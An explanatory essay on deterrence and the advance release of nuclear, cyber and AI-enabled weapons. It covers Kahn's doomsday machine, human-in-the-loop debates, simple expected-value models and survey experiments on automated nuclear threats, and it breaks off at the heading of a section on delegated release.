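# Timed, automatic and delegated release of AI-enabled and cyber weapons, and its effect on deterrence

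## Deterrence, and what it means to release a weapon in advance

The leaders of a state usually decide to use a weapon at the moment of use. They can also decide earlier, by setting a timer, connecting the weapon to sensors, or handing the choice to a subordinate or a computer system. Advance release is the term for all three arrangements. Governments have considered it mainly for nuclear weapons, because a surprise attack could kill the people who would order the reply. Whether to use advance release is now also a question for cyber weapons and weapons that rely on artificial intelligence (AI).

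In May 2026 the South Korean government released the text of North Korea's revised constitution. Article 89 gives command of the nuclear forces to the chairman of the State Affairs Commission, Kim Jong Un, and allows him to delegate the authority to use them to the nuclear command organization. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026) connects the change with two South Korean concepts, "Kill Chain" and "Korea Massive Punishment and Retaliation", which provide for precision strikes on the North's missile launchers and decision-making bodies. If only Kim can order a launch, a single successful strike might end the North's ability to retaliate, but killing him would not have that effect if he had already delegated the authority.

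According to 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026), the new constitutional text most likely publicizes wartime planning that has existed for years and that North Korea had already written into its 2022 law on nuclear forces. Under that law, the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* reported, a nuclear strike follows "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system. Babel's *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike* links the amendment to events of early 2026, including the killing of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on February 28. Those events might explain why Pyongyang wanted the provision in its constitution, but the 2022 clause predates them.

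It is also unclear what "automatically" means here. The word suggests that a machine would launch the strike, but the analyst Ankit Panda, in The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through*, thought the wording might mean that a senior official would authorize it if Kim were dead. These two arrangements fail in different ways.

### How threats deter

To deter someone is to keep them from acting by making them fear the consequences. Most of the vocabulary comes from the economist Thomas Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966), which Biddle's *Coercion Theory* (2020) explains for military readers. Deterrence by punishment threatens to hurt the attacker in return, as the United States threatened the Soviet Union with nuclear retaliation. Deterrence by denial persuades the attacker that the attack will fail. PolicyEd, citing the American general H. R. McMaster, gives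 Taiwan's air defences and shore-to-ship missiles as an example. Plans for the advance release of nuclear weapons almost always threaten punishment, because they take effect after defence has failed.

Compellence, a term Schelling coined, is a threat meant to make an adversary do something or stop doing it. In 1956 President Eisenhower used economic and diplomatic threats to make Britain, France and Israel halt their operations against Egypt. Compellence is harder than deterrence. Biddle cites a review of five empirical studies that puts its success rate at about 35 percent. Lecture notes from UC San Diego add that compellence comes with a definite deadline. Deterrence can continue indefinitely without one, and this difference is one reason the subject involves timing.

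A threat's credibility is how likely the threatened party thinks it is that the other side will carry it out. Isegoria's *Nations have been known to bluff* (2026) reprints a passage in which Schelling observes that nobody doubts American troops would defend California, but that he had heard Frenchmen doubt American troops would defend France. The troops and missiles are the same in both cases, but observers judge American intentions differently. RAND's *What Deters and Why* (2018) states more generally that the value of any deterrent step depends entirely on how the potential aggressor perceives it. A retaliation system that the adversary has never heard of, or does not believe in, therefore adds nothing to deterrence, however well it works. The main argument for advance release is that a leader's threat becomes more credible when the leader gives up the chance to back down.

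A threat of punishment also needs weapons that survive an enemy's first attack. The ability to retaliate after such an attack is called second-strike capability. *The Fragile Balance of Terror*, by Narang and Sagan, begins from Albert Wohlstetter's 1958 paper, which disputed the common belief that two thermonuclear arsenals balance each other automatically. Bombers on a known airfield may be destroyed in the first hour of a war, but a submarine at sea will probably survive it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) counts submarines and mobile missile launchers as the most survivable forces and warns that AI-enhanced tracking could erode confidence in them.

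Surviving weapons are of little use if nobody is left to order their launch. Decapitation is an attack meant to kill or cut off the leaders who could order retaliation. The strike that killed Khamenei also killed about 40 key military officials, according to Babel, though Iran had no nuclear arsenal to retaliate with. Nuclear-armed states are exposed to such an attack because in practically all of them the authority to order nuclear use appears to rest with a single head of state, as the Nautilus Institute's *NC3 Decision Making* notes.

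*Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) defines crisis stability as the absence of an incentive to use nuclear weapons first. If two states both have missiles that would not survive a first strike, each has a reason to fire first in a crisis, even if both would prefer peace. Releasing weapons in advance can strengthen or weaken this stability. If retaliation no longer depends on one leader's survival, an enemy has less reason to try to kill that leader. But the *Introduction* to a *Texas National Security Review* roundtable on emerging technologies lists pre-delegation among the responses to vulnerable forces that could reduce stability further. Under pre-delegation, a leader authorizes named commanders in advance to use weapons under stated conditions.

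### The always/never dilemma

The political scientist Peter Feaver named the underlying problem the "always/never" dilemma. In War on the Rocks' summary, nuclear weapons should always launch when a legitimate authority orders it, and never otherwise. The blog post *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* reproduces a passage in which Scott Sagan concludes that political leaders have asked the American nuclear commands "to do the impossible".

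Making weapons safer from accidental use tends to make them less dependable when needed, and vice versa. Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, describes this trade-off in terms of readiness. Weapons that can fire at a moment's notice, or that a trigger sets off automatically, are more likely to go off inadvertently, while weapons with many safeguards, kept apart from the command network, are more likely to be lost to an enemy attack before anyone can use them.

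The roundtable's *Introduction* retells an incident from Sagan's research that shows how small the cause of an error can be. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, a bear climbing into a military base near Duluth, Minnesota, set off alerts across the region. At Volk airfield in Wisconsin, the wrong alarm sounded, the one that announced the start of a war. An officer recognized the mistake before nuclear-armed interceptors took off. The readiness that "always" required had nearly sent nuclear weapons into the air, and one person's judgment upheld "never". Every form of advance release shifts this balance towards "always", and the forms differ mainly in how much room they leave for someone to catch such a mistake.

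### Timed, automatic and delegated release

Release is the decision or event after which a weapon will go off unless something stops it. In each kind of advance release, leaders decide before the occasion arises.

- **Timed release** occurs at a given moment, or when a countdown ends and nobody has reset it.
- **Automatic release** occurs when sensor readings or other data meet a condition, with no human decision at the time. The Soviet Perimeter system is the usual nuclear example, although accounts differ on how automatic it was.
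- **Delegated release** occurs when a subordinate, human or machine, decides on it under authority given in advance. President Eisenhower's 1957 authorization to American commanders, the starting point of Feaver and Geers's *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, is an early case.

A dead man's switch is a device that acts when an expected signal stops arriving. It counts as timed release if it acts simply because a countdown ran out without being restarted, and as automatic release if it also checks other data before acting.

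The other boundary is between automatic release and delegation to a machine. A device that fires when ground tremors exceed a set level is automatic because it applies a rule that people wrote. Owners delegate the decision when they let an AI system weigh conflicting reports and choose whether, when or at what to fire. Many real systems would fall between the two. For example, a trained classifier that labels a radar track "attack" does not select the response, but no person wrote down exactly what it counts as an attack. It is reasonable to treat such a system as automatic as long as its output leads to one fixed action.

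In practice, the arrangements differ in what triggers release, who can still stop it, whether the adversary knows of it, and whether anyone can undo the effect. The table compares one example of each kind on these four points.

| Example | What triggers release? | Who can still stop it? | Does the adversary know? | Can anyone undo the effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timed: hostile code that runs on a chosen date | A clock | The attacker, if it still has access; the defender, if it finds the code | Normally not | Often |
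| Automatic: a nuclear strike that depends on sensors | Readings that fit a preset pattern, or a missing signal | Anyone able to switch the system off in time | Only if the owner discloses it | No |
| Delegated: Britain's letters of last resort | A submarine commander's judgment that the government is gone | The commander | It knows of the letters but not their contents | No |

Each new British prime minister writes four identical letters by hand, one for each missile submarine, and the crew keeps its copy in a safe inside another safe, according to Forces News' *The mysterious instructions to Britain's Trident-armed subs in case of nuclear apocalypse*. The War Zone's *Letters Of Last Resort Are Post-Apocalyptic Orders for UK Vanguard Sub Crews* explains that the instructions apply if an attack has killed or incapacitated both the prime minister and a designated second person. The instructions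 are secret. Pashby's *Command options for PMs' apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains* reports that when Andy Burnham succeeded Keir Starmer in 2026, the Ministry of Defence answered a freedom of information request by stating that it held no information on the options open to a prime minister. An adversary therefore knows that Britain could retaliate after the destruction of London, but not whether it would.

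The answers in the last two columns depend more on the weapon than on the kind of release. Lindsay points out that nuclear damage is severe and irreversible, while victims can often repair the effects of a cyber operation once they discover it. He also finds that a state can show an enemy its missiles and still use them, but if it reveals its access to the enemy's network, the enemy can close off that access and remove the threat.

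### Hard cases

A landmine is the simplest form of automatic release. A soldier buries it and a footstep sets it off, possibly years later, with no computer involved. Mines are also prone to false triggers, which are releases when the event the weapon was meant to answer has not happened. The pressure plate reacts to a farmer as it does to an infantryman. Mines illustrate the third question too, because a marked minefield deters by denial, since an army can see it and go elsewhere, but a hidden one deters nobody until it has killed someone.

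When an ultimatum's deadline passes, leaders usually still have to order the attack, and they may decide to extend the deadline instead. With timed release, the weapon goes off at the deadline even if everyone in the government that issued the ultimatum does nothing. An adversary may be unable to tell which of the two it faces, because both announcements can give the same date.

Launch on warning, in which a state fires its missiles after its sensors report an incoming attack but before the attack lands, is harder to classify. The United States and Russia both maintain forces that can do this, as the Hudson Institute notes. Because a human leader decides after the warning arrives, the definition puts launch on warning outside advance release. But the leader may have only minutes to decide, as Shanahan observes, and must rely on sensor data that he or she cannot check in that time. In 1983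 the Soviet Union's partly automated Oko warning system malfunctioned and falsely reported an American missile attack. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report to be an error. It is difficult to know whether such an episode shows that the safeguards work or that they almost failed, a problem Sagan calls the "catch 22 of close calls." The case does show that a person can make a real decision and still have very little information to base it on.

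The last case is a person who approves whatever a machine recommends. Shanahan expects automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too much, to be worst under the time pressure and stress of a crisis. The person formally holds the authority. But if they have no independent information, no time to look for any and no practice in refusing, the decision has in effect passed to the machine, and the arrangement is more accurately called delegated release. There is no agreed point at which this happens. Evidence would have to come from exercises, for instance from how often operators reject a recommendation that the organizers know to be wrong, because no one has a record of real nuclear decisions of this sort.

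### Human in, on and out of the loop

Debates about military automation use a different set of labels. With a human *in* the loop, the system waits for a person to approve each use of force, which rules out automatic release as defined above. With a human *on* the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene, so release can be automatic but is subject to a veto. With a human *out of* the loop, release can be automatic and nobody can stop it.

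Labels such as "in the loop" and "on the loop" are of limited use because they indicate that a person is present, but not how much time that person has, what information they receive, or whether they could realistically refuse. Launch on warning has a human in the loop, and so does a system whose operator approves everything, yet a supervisor on the loop with an hour to intervene may have more real control than the human in either case. Whether a human is in the loop also depends on which decisions are counted. Someone chooses where to bury a landmine, even though no one chooses when it explodes.

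Su and colleagues find that governments broadly agree humans should keep control of nuclear decisions, but have no shared definition of human control and no clear account of which actions it covers. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that AI must never replace human judgment in authorizing or executing a nuclear launch. Their agreement leaves out earlier steps, such as warning and analysis, through which a machine could influence that judgment. France, Britain and the United States had gone further in a 2022 UN working paper, which promised human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use. The draft of a later American declaration on military AI had similar wording, but Shanahan notes that it is missing from the final version.

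American policy on autonomous weapons in general does not use the phrase "in the loop". In 2012 the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 defined an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets "without further intervention by a human operator" (quoted by the Federation of American Scientists). The directive does not ban such systems. The Department of Defense revised it in 2023 but kept the requirement that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the department for leaving that phrase ambiguous, and the criticism is fair because an official could call almost any level appropriate. A further update is pending, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* criticizes the continued use of terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised"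 interchangeably.

### Cyber weapons and AI-enabled weapons

A cyber weapon is code used to disrupt, damage or take over computers or the machines they control. Stuxnet, which sabotaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme and came to light in 2010, is the standard example of one with physical effects. Code that only copies information is a tool of espionage, although the same access can often be used for an attack too. An implant is hostile code that an attacker places in a network for later use, which makes it the cyber weapon best suited to advance release.

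An AI-enabled weapon uses an AI system to help find, choose or strike a target. A drone that recognizes vehicles by itself is an example. Some cyber weapons are also AI-enabled. An AI agent, which is an AI system that plans and carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little supervision, could conduct an entire intrusion. Its owners delegate release if they let it choose when to attack, but the release is timed if they set the date themselves, even if the agent handles everything else.

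## Why giving up control can make a threat more believable

A government cannot undo a nuclear attack by retaliating. The bases or cities are already gone, and a counterstrike may lead the enemy to destroy whatever is left. The argument for giving up control starts from this problem and has four steps:

1. Once deterrence has failed, it may be irrational for the victim to retaliate.
2. The adversary knows this, and therefore doubts that the victim will do so.
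3. If the victim has already given up the choice, that reason for doubt disappears.
4. An adversary that is nearly certain of retaliation does not attack.

If all four steps hold, the weapon never goes off. The state commits itself to a disastrous act because it expects the commitment to prevent the situation that would trigger that act.

In a 1960 passage quoted in John Wohlstetter's *Herman Kahn* (2010), Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, expected that a president who calmed down and took stock after an attack would see little sense in revenge, because it would repair nothing. This is most plausible after a limited attack. If the enemy has destroyed missile silos but spared the cities, the victim still has its cities to lose if it retaliates. It is also plausible when the victim is an ally. The political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) note in *Out of the Loop*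 that the French president Charles de Gaulle questioned whether the United States would "trade New York for Paris".

The second step is less secure. Leaders may retaliate out of anger or duty, or because their officers have already begun to carry out a plan. Kahn himself thought that an enemy who was fairly sure of American restraint would still have to worry about accident, irresponsibility and desperation. An adversary can therefore never be sure whether the victim will retaliate, and deterrence depends on whether its fear of retaliation is great enough to prevent an attack.

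### How much doubt is too much

Suppose a state is considering an attack that will bring it a gain g if the victim does not respond and a loss L if the victim retaliates. If the attacker puts the probability of retaliation at p, the expected value of attacking is (1 − p)g − pL. Attacking does not pay when this value is negative, which is the case when

p > g / (g + L)

Suppose an attacker gains g = 1 if the victim does not retaliate and loses L = 9 if it does. The attack is then worthwhile only if the attacker expects retaliation less than 10% of the time. If the attacker expects the victim's leaders to retaliate 5% of the time, the attack is worth 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5, so the threat does not deter the attacker. A mechanism that retaliates 95% of the time, with the same weapons and the same damage, reduces the value of the attack to −8.5.

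These numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends on them:

| Gain g | Loss L | Threshold for p | Does a 5% chance deter? | Does a 95% chance deter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10% | No | Yes |
| 1 | 99 | 1% | Yes | Yes |
| 20 | 1 | about 95.2% | No | No |

In the second row, the loss is so large that even leaders who are reluctant to retaliate deter the attack, so the mechanism is unnecessary. Kahn believed that relations between nuclear powers were like this. In Wohlstetter's selection, Kahn says that a certain but small punishment may deter criminals best, while a small risk of utter destruction may work better on nations. The third row describes a desperate attacker, such as a regime that expects to fall unless it strikes, which attacks whether or not a machine would retaliate.

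Advance release changes the outcome only when the attacker would risk retaliation ordered by leaders but not retaliation triggered by a mechanism. A full-scale nuclear attack on a great power probably does not fit this case, because the attacker could lose so much. A limited attack fits better, as does an attack on an ally, where the attacker may think the chance of nuclear retaliation is close to zero.

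### Chicken, cliff edges and tied hands

Schelling looked for ways a state could raise its adversary's estimate of p even though it did not want to carry out the threat. His best-known illustration is the game of chicken. Two drivers race towards each other, and the first to swerve loses. If neither swerves, both may die. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to swerve to avoid a crash. This works only if the other driver sees the wheel go in time to react and can still steer.

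In another of Schelling's examples, two mountain climbers are tied together and one wants something from the other. A threat to jump would be hard to believe, since both would die. But the climber can move closer to the edge or lift one foot, which increases the chance that both will fall. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". It is easier to believe because the climber only has to accept a risk of dying, which the other can end by giving in.

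The driver without a steering wheel is certain to go straight on, while the climber at the edge might slip but can also step back. An automated weapon resembles the driver in that it is supposed to respond without fail when an adversary crosses a stated line, and the climber in that it may go off by accident when nobody has crossed it.

Political scientists call this technique tying hands, after a 1997 article by James Fearon. A leader can tie their hands with words alone. If they threaten an adversary in public and then back down, voters may punish them for the inconsistency, a penalty scholars call audience costs. Schwartz and Horowitz write that the prospect of punishment gives the leader a reason to carry out the threat, and that only a fairly determined leader would accept that prospect in the first place. They cite a 2014 study in which Matthew Fuhrmann and Todd Sechser found that countries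 that had a defence pact with a nuclear power were less often the targets of violent disputes. In 2017, however, Fuhrmann and Sechser concluded that nuclear threats made for offensive purposes generally fail because nobody believes them.

A public threat makes backing down more damaging for a leader, but the leader can still do it. Putting missiles on high alert or giving junior officers launch authority also leaves a choice, because a person still has to decide to fire. Automation is supposed to remove that last decision. In *Delegating Destruction*, the journal version of their study, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) quote the political scientist Dan Reiter, who regards a computer with the power to carry out a commitment as perhaps the most extreme way for leaders to tie their own hands. In his words, a computer is "untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal". Schwartz and Horowitz add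 that people must still choose to build the system, switch it on and not override it.

### Kahn's doomsday machine

Kahn had already described an extreme version of this idea in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), in a passage that Air Force Magazine reprinted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014). He imagined a device, costing perhaps $10 billion, whose only function was to destroy all human life. It would sit deep underground, and a computer would connect it to hundreds of sensors across the United States. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded on American territory, the computer would set it off. A Soviet leader who ordered such an attack would kill himself and his entire population.

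According to Wohlstetter, Kahn listed six desirable characteristics of a deterrent: frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, non-accident-prone and controllable. The doomsday machine does very well on the first four. Whether it is non-accident-prone would depend on avoiding coding errors, which Kahn called an important technical consideration, and it is not controllable. Being inexorable conflicts with being controllable, because nobody can stop an inexorable deterrent, so a designer who improves one of these qualities usually gives up some of the other. The always/never dilemma therefore applies to the threat as well as the weapon.

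Kahn accepted that the machine would give deterrence its best chance of working. He rejected it because, if deterrence failed, it would kill too many people and nobody could intervene. Replacing the computer with human operators did not satisfy him, since a few people would then hold the power of life and death over the whole world. He was surprised by how unanimously others rejected it too. He had once hesitated to discuss the machine at all, in case a colonel drew up a formal requirement for one.

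Kahn worried more about the Homicide Pact Machine, his name for a milder version of the doomsday machine. If deterrence fails, it automatically destroys both countries but not the whole world. It has many of the doomsday machine's faults to a lesser degree, and Kahn considered it dangerous because some people had stopped finding it bizarre. It is also much closer to something a state might build.

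### The defender's calculation

The attacker's calculation leaves out everything Kahn objected to. A state considering automating its retaliation must also count what happens if the threat fails or the machine fires by mistake. The numbers below are again invented.

Under human control, the state faces a 2% chance each year of an attack that causes a loss of 100 units, so its expected loss is 2 units a year. Automation makes attacks rarer but more damaging. Leaders can answer a limited attack with a limited response, or negotiate, whereas the machine launches and the enemy replies in full. Under automation, every attack or false trigger therefore causes a loss of 1,000 units.

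| Arrangement | Yearly chance of attack | Yearly chance of a false trigger | Cost of each event | Expected yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | 2% | 0 | 100 | 2 |
| Automation, attacks much rarer | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1,000 | 2 |
| Automation, attacks somewhat rarer | 0.5% | 0 | 1,000 | 5 |

Automation is worthwhile only if attacks and false triggers together stay below 0.2% a year. If it reduces attacks to 0.1% a year, false triggers must also stay below 0.1%. If it reduces attacks only to 0.5%, it is not worthwhile even with perfect sensors, although it prevents three attacks out of four.

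The example is biased against automation in one respect, because it assumes that human control never leads to an accidental war. If human error adds a 0.1% yearly chance of an accidental war with a loss of 1,000, the expected loss under human control rises to 3, and the limit for automation rises from 0.2% to 0.3%.

The tenfold difference in harm is a larger assumption. Suppose instead that the enemy would fire everything it has in any attack, so that the harm from an attack is 1,000 under either arrangement. Human control then has an expected harm of 20, and automation is the better choice as long as attacks and false triggers together stay below 2% a year. Automation is therefore easier to justify against an all-out surprise attack than against a limited one. But leaders have most reason to hold back after a limited attack, so threats to retaliate for one are the hardest to believe. The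 first step of the argument is thus strongest for limited attacks, where automation would do most harm.

A state would also find it hard to establish the system's false-trigger rate. Even a rate of 0.1% a year means almost a 5% chance of at least one false trigger over 50 years. To show from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 0.1% a year, a state would have to run the system for about 3,000 years without a false trigger. Engineers can test components and run simulations, but the reliability of those tests is limited by their assumptions about what real attacks and malfunctions look like. Schwartz and Horowitz note that there is very little real-world data on nuclear war with which to train such a system.

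Kahn gave people a similar choice around 1960, between an invulnerable system with a 1% risk of accidental war and a system that was safe against accidents but vulnerable to a clever attack. According to Wohlstetter, most people chose the vulnerable one. This suggests that many people consider a risk of war started by their own side's mistake worse than an equal risk of attack, though it does not settle what a government should do.

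### The experiments of Schwartz and Horowitz

No state is known to have coerced another with a fully automated nuclear threat, so there are no historical cases from which to measure the effect. Schwartz and Horowitz instead ran three survey experiments in Britain and registered their hypotheses in advance.

All three used the same basic scenario. In 2030, after the war between Russia and Ukraine has formally ended, Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member that Britain is bound by treaty to help defend. Vladimir Putin announces that Russia will launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin keeps the decision for himself. In the other, he announces that Russian AI systems will launch automatically if early-warning systems detect a NATO missile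 launch or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed his order, and in the automated version the system is on.

To measure credibility, the researchers then asked respondents to estimate the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line. They measured effectiveness by asking how strongly respondents supported or opposed crossing it. They also asked respondents to estimate the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by mistake even if NATO held back.

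| | Study 1 (September 2023) | Study 2 (February 2024) | Study 3 (October 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 800 UK adults | About 1,060 UK adults | 117 Members of Parliament (MPs) |
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher with automation | Significantly higher with automation | 39.1% with automation, 38.5% without; not significant |
| Willingness to defy the threat | Significantly lower with automation | Lower, but not significantly | About 9 points lower with automation |
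| Perceived risk of accidental use | More than 13 points higher with automation | Significantly higher with automation | 28.2% with automation, 26.3% without; not significant |

In Study 1, 20% of those who read the automated version strongly opposed defying Putin, compared with 10.9% of those who read the other version. Even so, 42% to 47% of respondents in each group supported defying him. Schwartz and Horowitz calculate that perceived credibility accounts for a little over a quarter of automation's effect on willingness to back down. Something else must explain the rest, perhaps dread of the machine itself or fear of an accident.

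Study 2 was a harder test. The researchers removed the sentence in Study 1's automated version saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision, because a real system might well include an override. They also removed the matching sentence about Putin from the other version. Automation still made the threat more credible, but its effect on willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

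The third study matters most for policy, since MPs are much closer to such decisions than the average voter. Only 117 MPs took part, so each read both versions, in random order. Automation made them less willing to defy Putin but hardly changed their estimate of whether he would use nuclear weapons. The sample was probably large enough to detect an effect like the public's 12 points, because it did show a significant difference of about four points between the automated threat and a vaguer warning.

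This combination fits poorly with the theory, in which leaders back down because they have come to believe the threat. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, and may have preferred the safer course because they could not reason or bargain with it. They may also have thought a retreat would be easier to justify to voters if they could point to an unprecedented machine. Both explanations are plausible, but neither requires the third step of the argument to be true, and if the second is right, automation only made a retreat easier to justify.

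In the vaguer warning, Putin told NATO to keep its missiles and aircraft away but did not mention nuclear weapons. MPs put the chance of nuclear use at 34.3% after this warning, 38.5% after the explicit threat under human control and 39.1% after the automated one. Almost all of the increase came from making the threat explicit, which a leader can do without building an automated system. The effect on willingness to back down was about nine percentage points when the researchers divided the MPs into those who supported defying Putin and those who did not, but only 0.18 of a point on the full seven-point scale.

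Most of these figures come from the May 2025 preprint. The January 2026 journal version does not change the main results, but it moves the comparison with the vaguer warning to an appendix and gives a p-value of about 0.02, instead of about 0.01, for the nine-point difference among MPs. (A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if automation had no effect.) *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), an article for a wider readership, gives the effect on credibility among the public as "over 13" points. It mentions more than 1,000 respondents, so the figure may come from Study 2.

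The experiments have two serious limits. The crisis was hypothetical, and people answering a questionnaire are not responsible for a war. Respondents were also told that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was on, whereas a real government would first face the difficulty of finding this out. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that uncertainty on this point could weaken the effect. In addition, Russia threatens in the scenario to use nuclear weapons first, in support of an invasion. The usual argument for building this kind of system is that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack has killed the country's leaders, and the results provide little evidence about that case.

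### When fear of accidents helps, and when it does not

The public's fear of accidents could help the coercer. Schwartz and Horowitz reason that brinkmanship depends on making the target feel that a disaster is possible, so a machine with a reputation for errors, like the loose foothold in Schelling's climber example, might frighten the target into retreat.

This reasoning holds only if the target can make itself safer by giving in. The climbers are out of danger once one concedes and the other steps back from the edge. The survey question, however, was about accidental use when NATO had not crossed the line. A machine that may go off even if the target complies gives the target less reason to comply.

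The risk of a false trigger makes attacking more attractive, because the adversary may be hit even if it holds back. Let q be the chance that the machine fires when the adversary does nothing. Holding back then has an expected loss of qL, and attacking is worse than holding back only when p exceeds (g + qL) / (g + L). With g = 1, L = 9 and no false triggers, the threshold is 10%, as before. It rises to 14.5% with a 5% chance of a false trigger, and to 55% with a 50% chance. The adversary may also decide to destroy or disable the machine before it fires. Accident risk helps the coercer if the machine is on only during a crisis and its owner switches it off when the target backs down. If the machine is always on, the target can't end the risk by backing down.

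### Secrecy, bluffing and proof

In the 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union has installed a doomsday machine but not yet announced it when a rogue American commander sends his bombers to attack. A single bomb from one B-52 triggers the machine, as Daniel Ellsberg, a former colleague of Kahn's at RAND, recounts in a book excerpt published by WTTW. The machine does all the harm that Kahn feared and deters nobody, because the third step of the argument requires the adversary to know that the choice is gone.

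Real states have often preferred secrecy. The Soviet Union did not announce Perimeter, and the owners of cyber weapons usually hide them.

After a state announces the system, the adversary still has to believe the announcement. Leaders dislike giving up control over decisions of this size, and an adversary who knows that will suspect a bluff. The state also cannot easily prove its claim. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that states are unlikely to share the system's source code, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. Even an unusually open government that showed visitors the launch computer would struggle to prove that no one had a hidden way to stop it.

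There are weaker forms of evidence. A state can stage a test, although this shows what the system can do, not whether it is currently on. Its leader can stake their reputation on a public statement. Adversaries can look for confirmation through spies and intercepted communications. They may also find the claim more believable if the country is losing a war or its ruler distrusts the army.

A threat may deter an attacker who does not fully believe it. The attacker whose threshold is 10% might assign a probability x to the claim that a 95% mechanism exists, and expect the leaders to retaliate 5% of the time if the claim is false. The overall chance of retaliation is then 0.95x + 0.05(1 − x), which exceeds 10% when x is greater than about 5.6%. An attacker who thinks the claim is probably a lie may therefore still be deterred. Schwartz and Horowitz argue more generally that a reasonable chance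 that the system exists may be enough to make the other side hesitate.

But if a 6% belief is enough to deter an adversary, the state has little reason to build the machine. A bluff would deter almost as well and could never go off by accident. Adversaries can work this out too, and will then be more doubtful of every such claim, including true ones. Schwartz and Horowitz expect that a state caught bluffing would have more trouble getting its later claims believed. Letting outsiders check the claim would reduce the temptation to lie, but a thorough check may show them how to defeat the system.

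### Off switches and gaps in the rules

Most governments would insist on an off switch in case of a false trigger, but a government that keeps one has not really given up control. An adversary that knows about the switch can attack and expect the surviving leaders to turn the weapon off, since they have the same reasons for restraint as before.

The switch restores only part of the original doubt. An automated system launches the missiles unless someone intervenes, whereas under ordinary command they stay in their silos until someone orders a launch. Confusion, disagreement and lack of time therefore make retaliation more likely under the automated system, instead of less likely as before. How much of the commitment remains depends on how quickly the leaders can act and how many of them must agree to stop the launch.

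Whether an off switch weakens the threat also depends on what the system is for. A system meant to guarantee retaliation after an attack kills the leaders can include an off switch and still deter, because dead leaders cannot use it. If the system is instead meant to overcome living leaders' reluctance to retaliate, an off switch defeats its purpose, because the adversary doubts the resolve of the people who hold the switch. The familiar image of a driver throwing away the steering wheel in a game of chicken fits only this second purpose. A state that fears decapitation wants its decision carried out if it can no longer give the order, and does not need to stop itself from changing its mind.

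An adversary can also get around a fixed rule by staying just outside it. Kahn's machine goes off after five nuclear explosions, so an attacker who knows the rule might set off four. The owner could lower the number to one, but that would cause more false triggers, or keep the number secret, but then an adversary might cross the line unknowingly. Kahn's sketch of a "Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine" extends the idea to lesser provocations. The United States would publish a criminal code for the Soviet Union, listing in detail every forbidden act, and the computer would blow up the world if it detected a violation. Unlike human leaders, the computer could not respond to a provocation that nobody foresaw unless its owners let it interpret the list for itself, which would turn automatic release into delegation.

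### Aggressors and rival machines

None of the four steps depends on who is in the right. Kahn's criminal code was already an attempt to dictate another country's behaviour, and in the Estonian scenario the same device is used for conquest. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green had warned in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) that states might automate nuclear launch, or threaten to, in the belief that it would give them a coercive advantage. They expected the most tempted states to be those that fear losing their second-strike capability, because such states would tolerate more technical risk.

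An invader that uses automation in this way shifts the burden of choice to its opponent. In the scenario, Russia has already taken Estonia and the automated system is on, so NATO must decide whether to trigger a nuclear strike. Schwartz and Horowitz observe that whether the threat counts as deterrence or compellence depends partly on viewpoint, since it deters NATO from intervening but also presses it to abandon a promise. Compellence is harder than deterrence, so an aggressor would want its demands to look like deterrence.

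The surveys offer little evidence that automating a nuclear threat alarms an aggressor's neighbours more than the threat alone does, although Kahn thought that many people would regard building a doomsday machine as the most provocative thing a country could do short of attacking. In Study 1, people who read the automated version did not see Russia as significantly more threatening than those who read the other version, and they were no more supportive of military spending or of keeping Britain's nuclear weapons. Responses may already have been close to the top of the scale, because any explicit nuclear threat caused alarm. Either way, the result removes one comforting reason to think that no government would automate such a threat.

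Kahn believed that the United States and the Soviet Union would not build a doomsday machine, mainly because both had too much to lose. He was less confident about other countries. In a passage that Wohlstetter quotes, Kahn foresaw countries with advanced military technology that would be desperate or ambitious enough to gamble everything.

The target can also give up control. In the game of chicken, throwing away the steering wheel helps only the driver who does it first. If both drivers do it at the same moment, they crash. Kahn predicted that the Soviets would rush to build a rival doomsday machine, and that each side would hurry to publish its criminal code before the other. He thought the two codes could hardly be compatible, since the first paragraph of each would probably forbid the opponent to build a doomsday machine.

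Even if the two sides avoid that collision, each side's safety now depends on the quality of the other's sensors. If one side's machine triggers falsely, the other's treats the result as a real attack. In the defender's example, automation was better than human control only if attacks and false triggers together stayed below 0.2% a year. Two machines that each misfire at a rate of 0.1% a year reach that limit even if neither government ever again attacks on purpose.

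## Delegated release: authority given in advance to commanders

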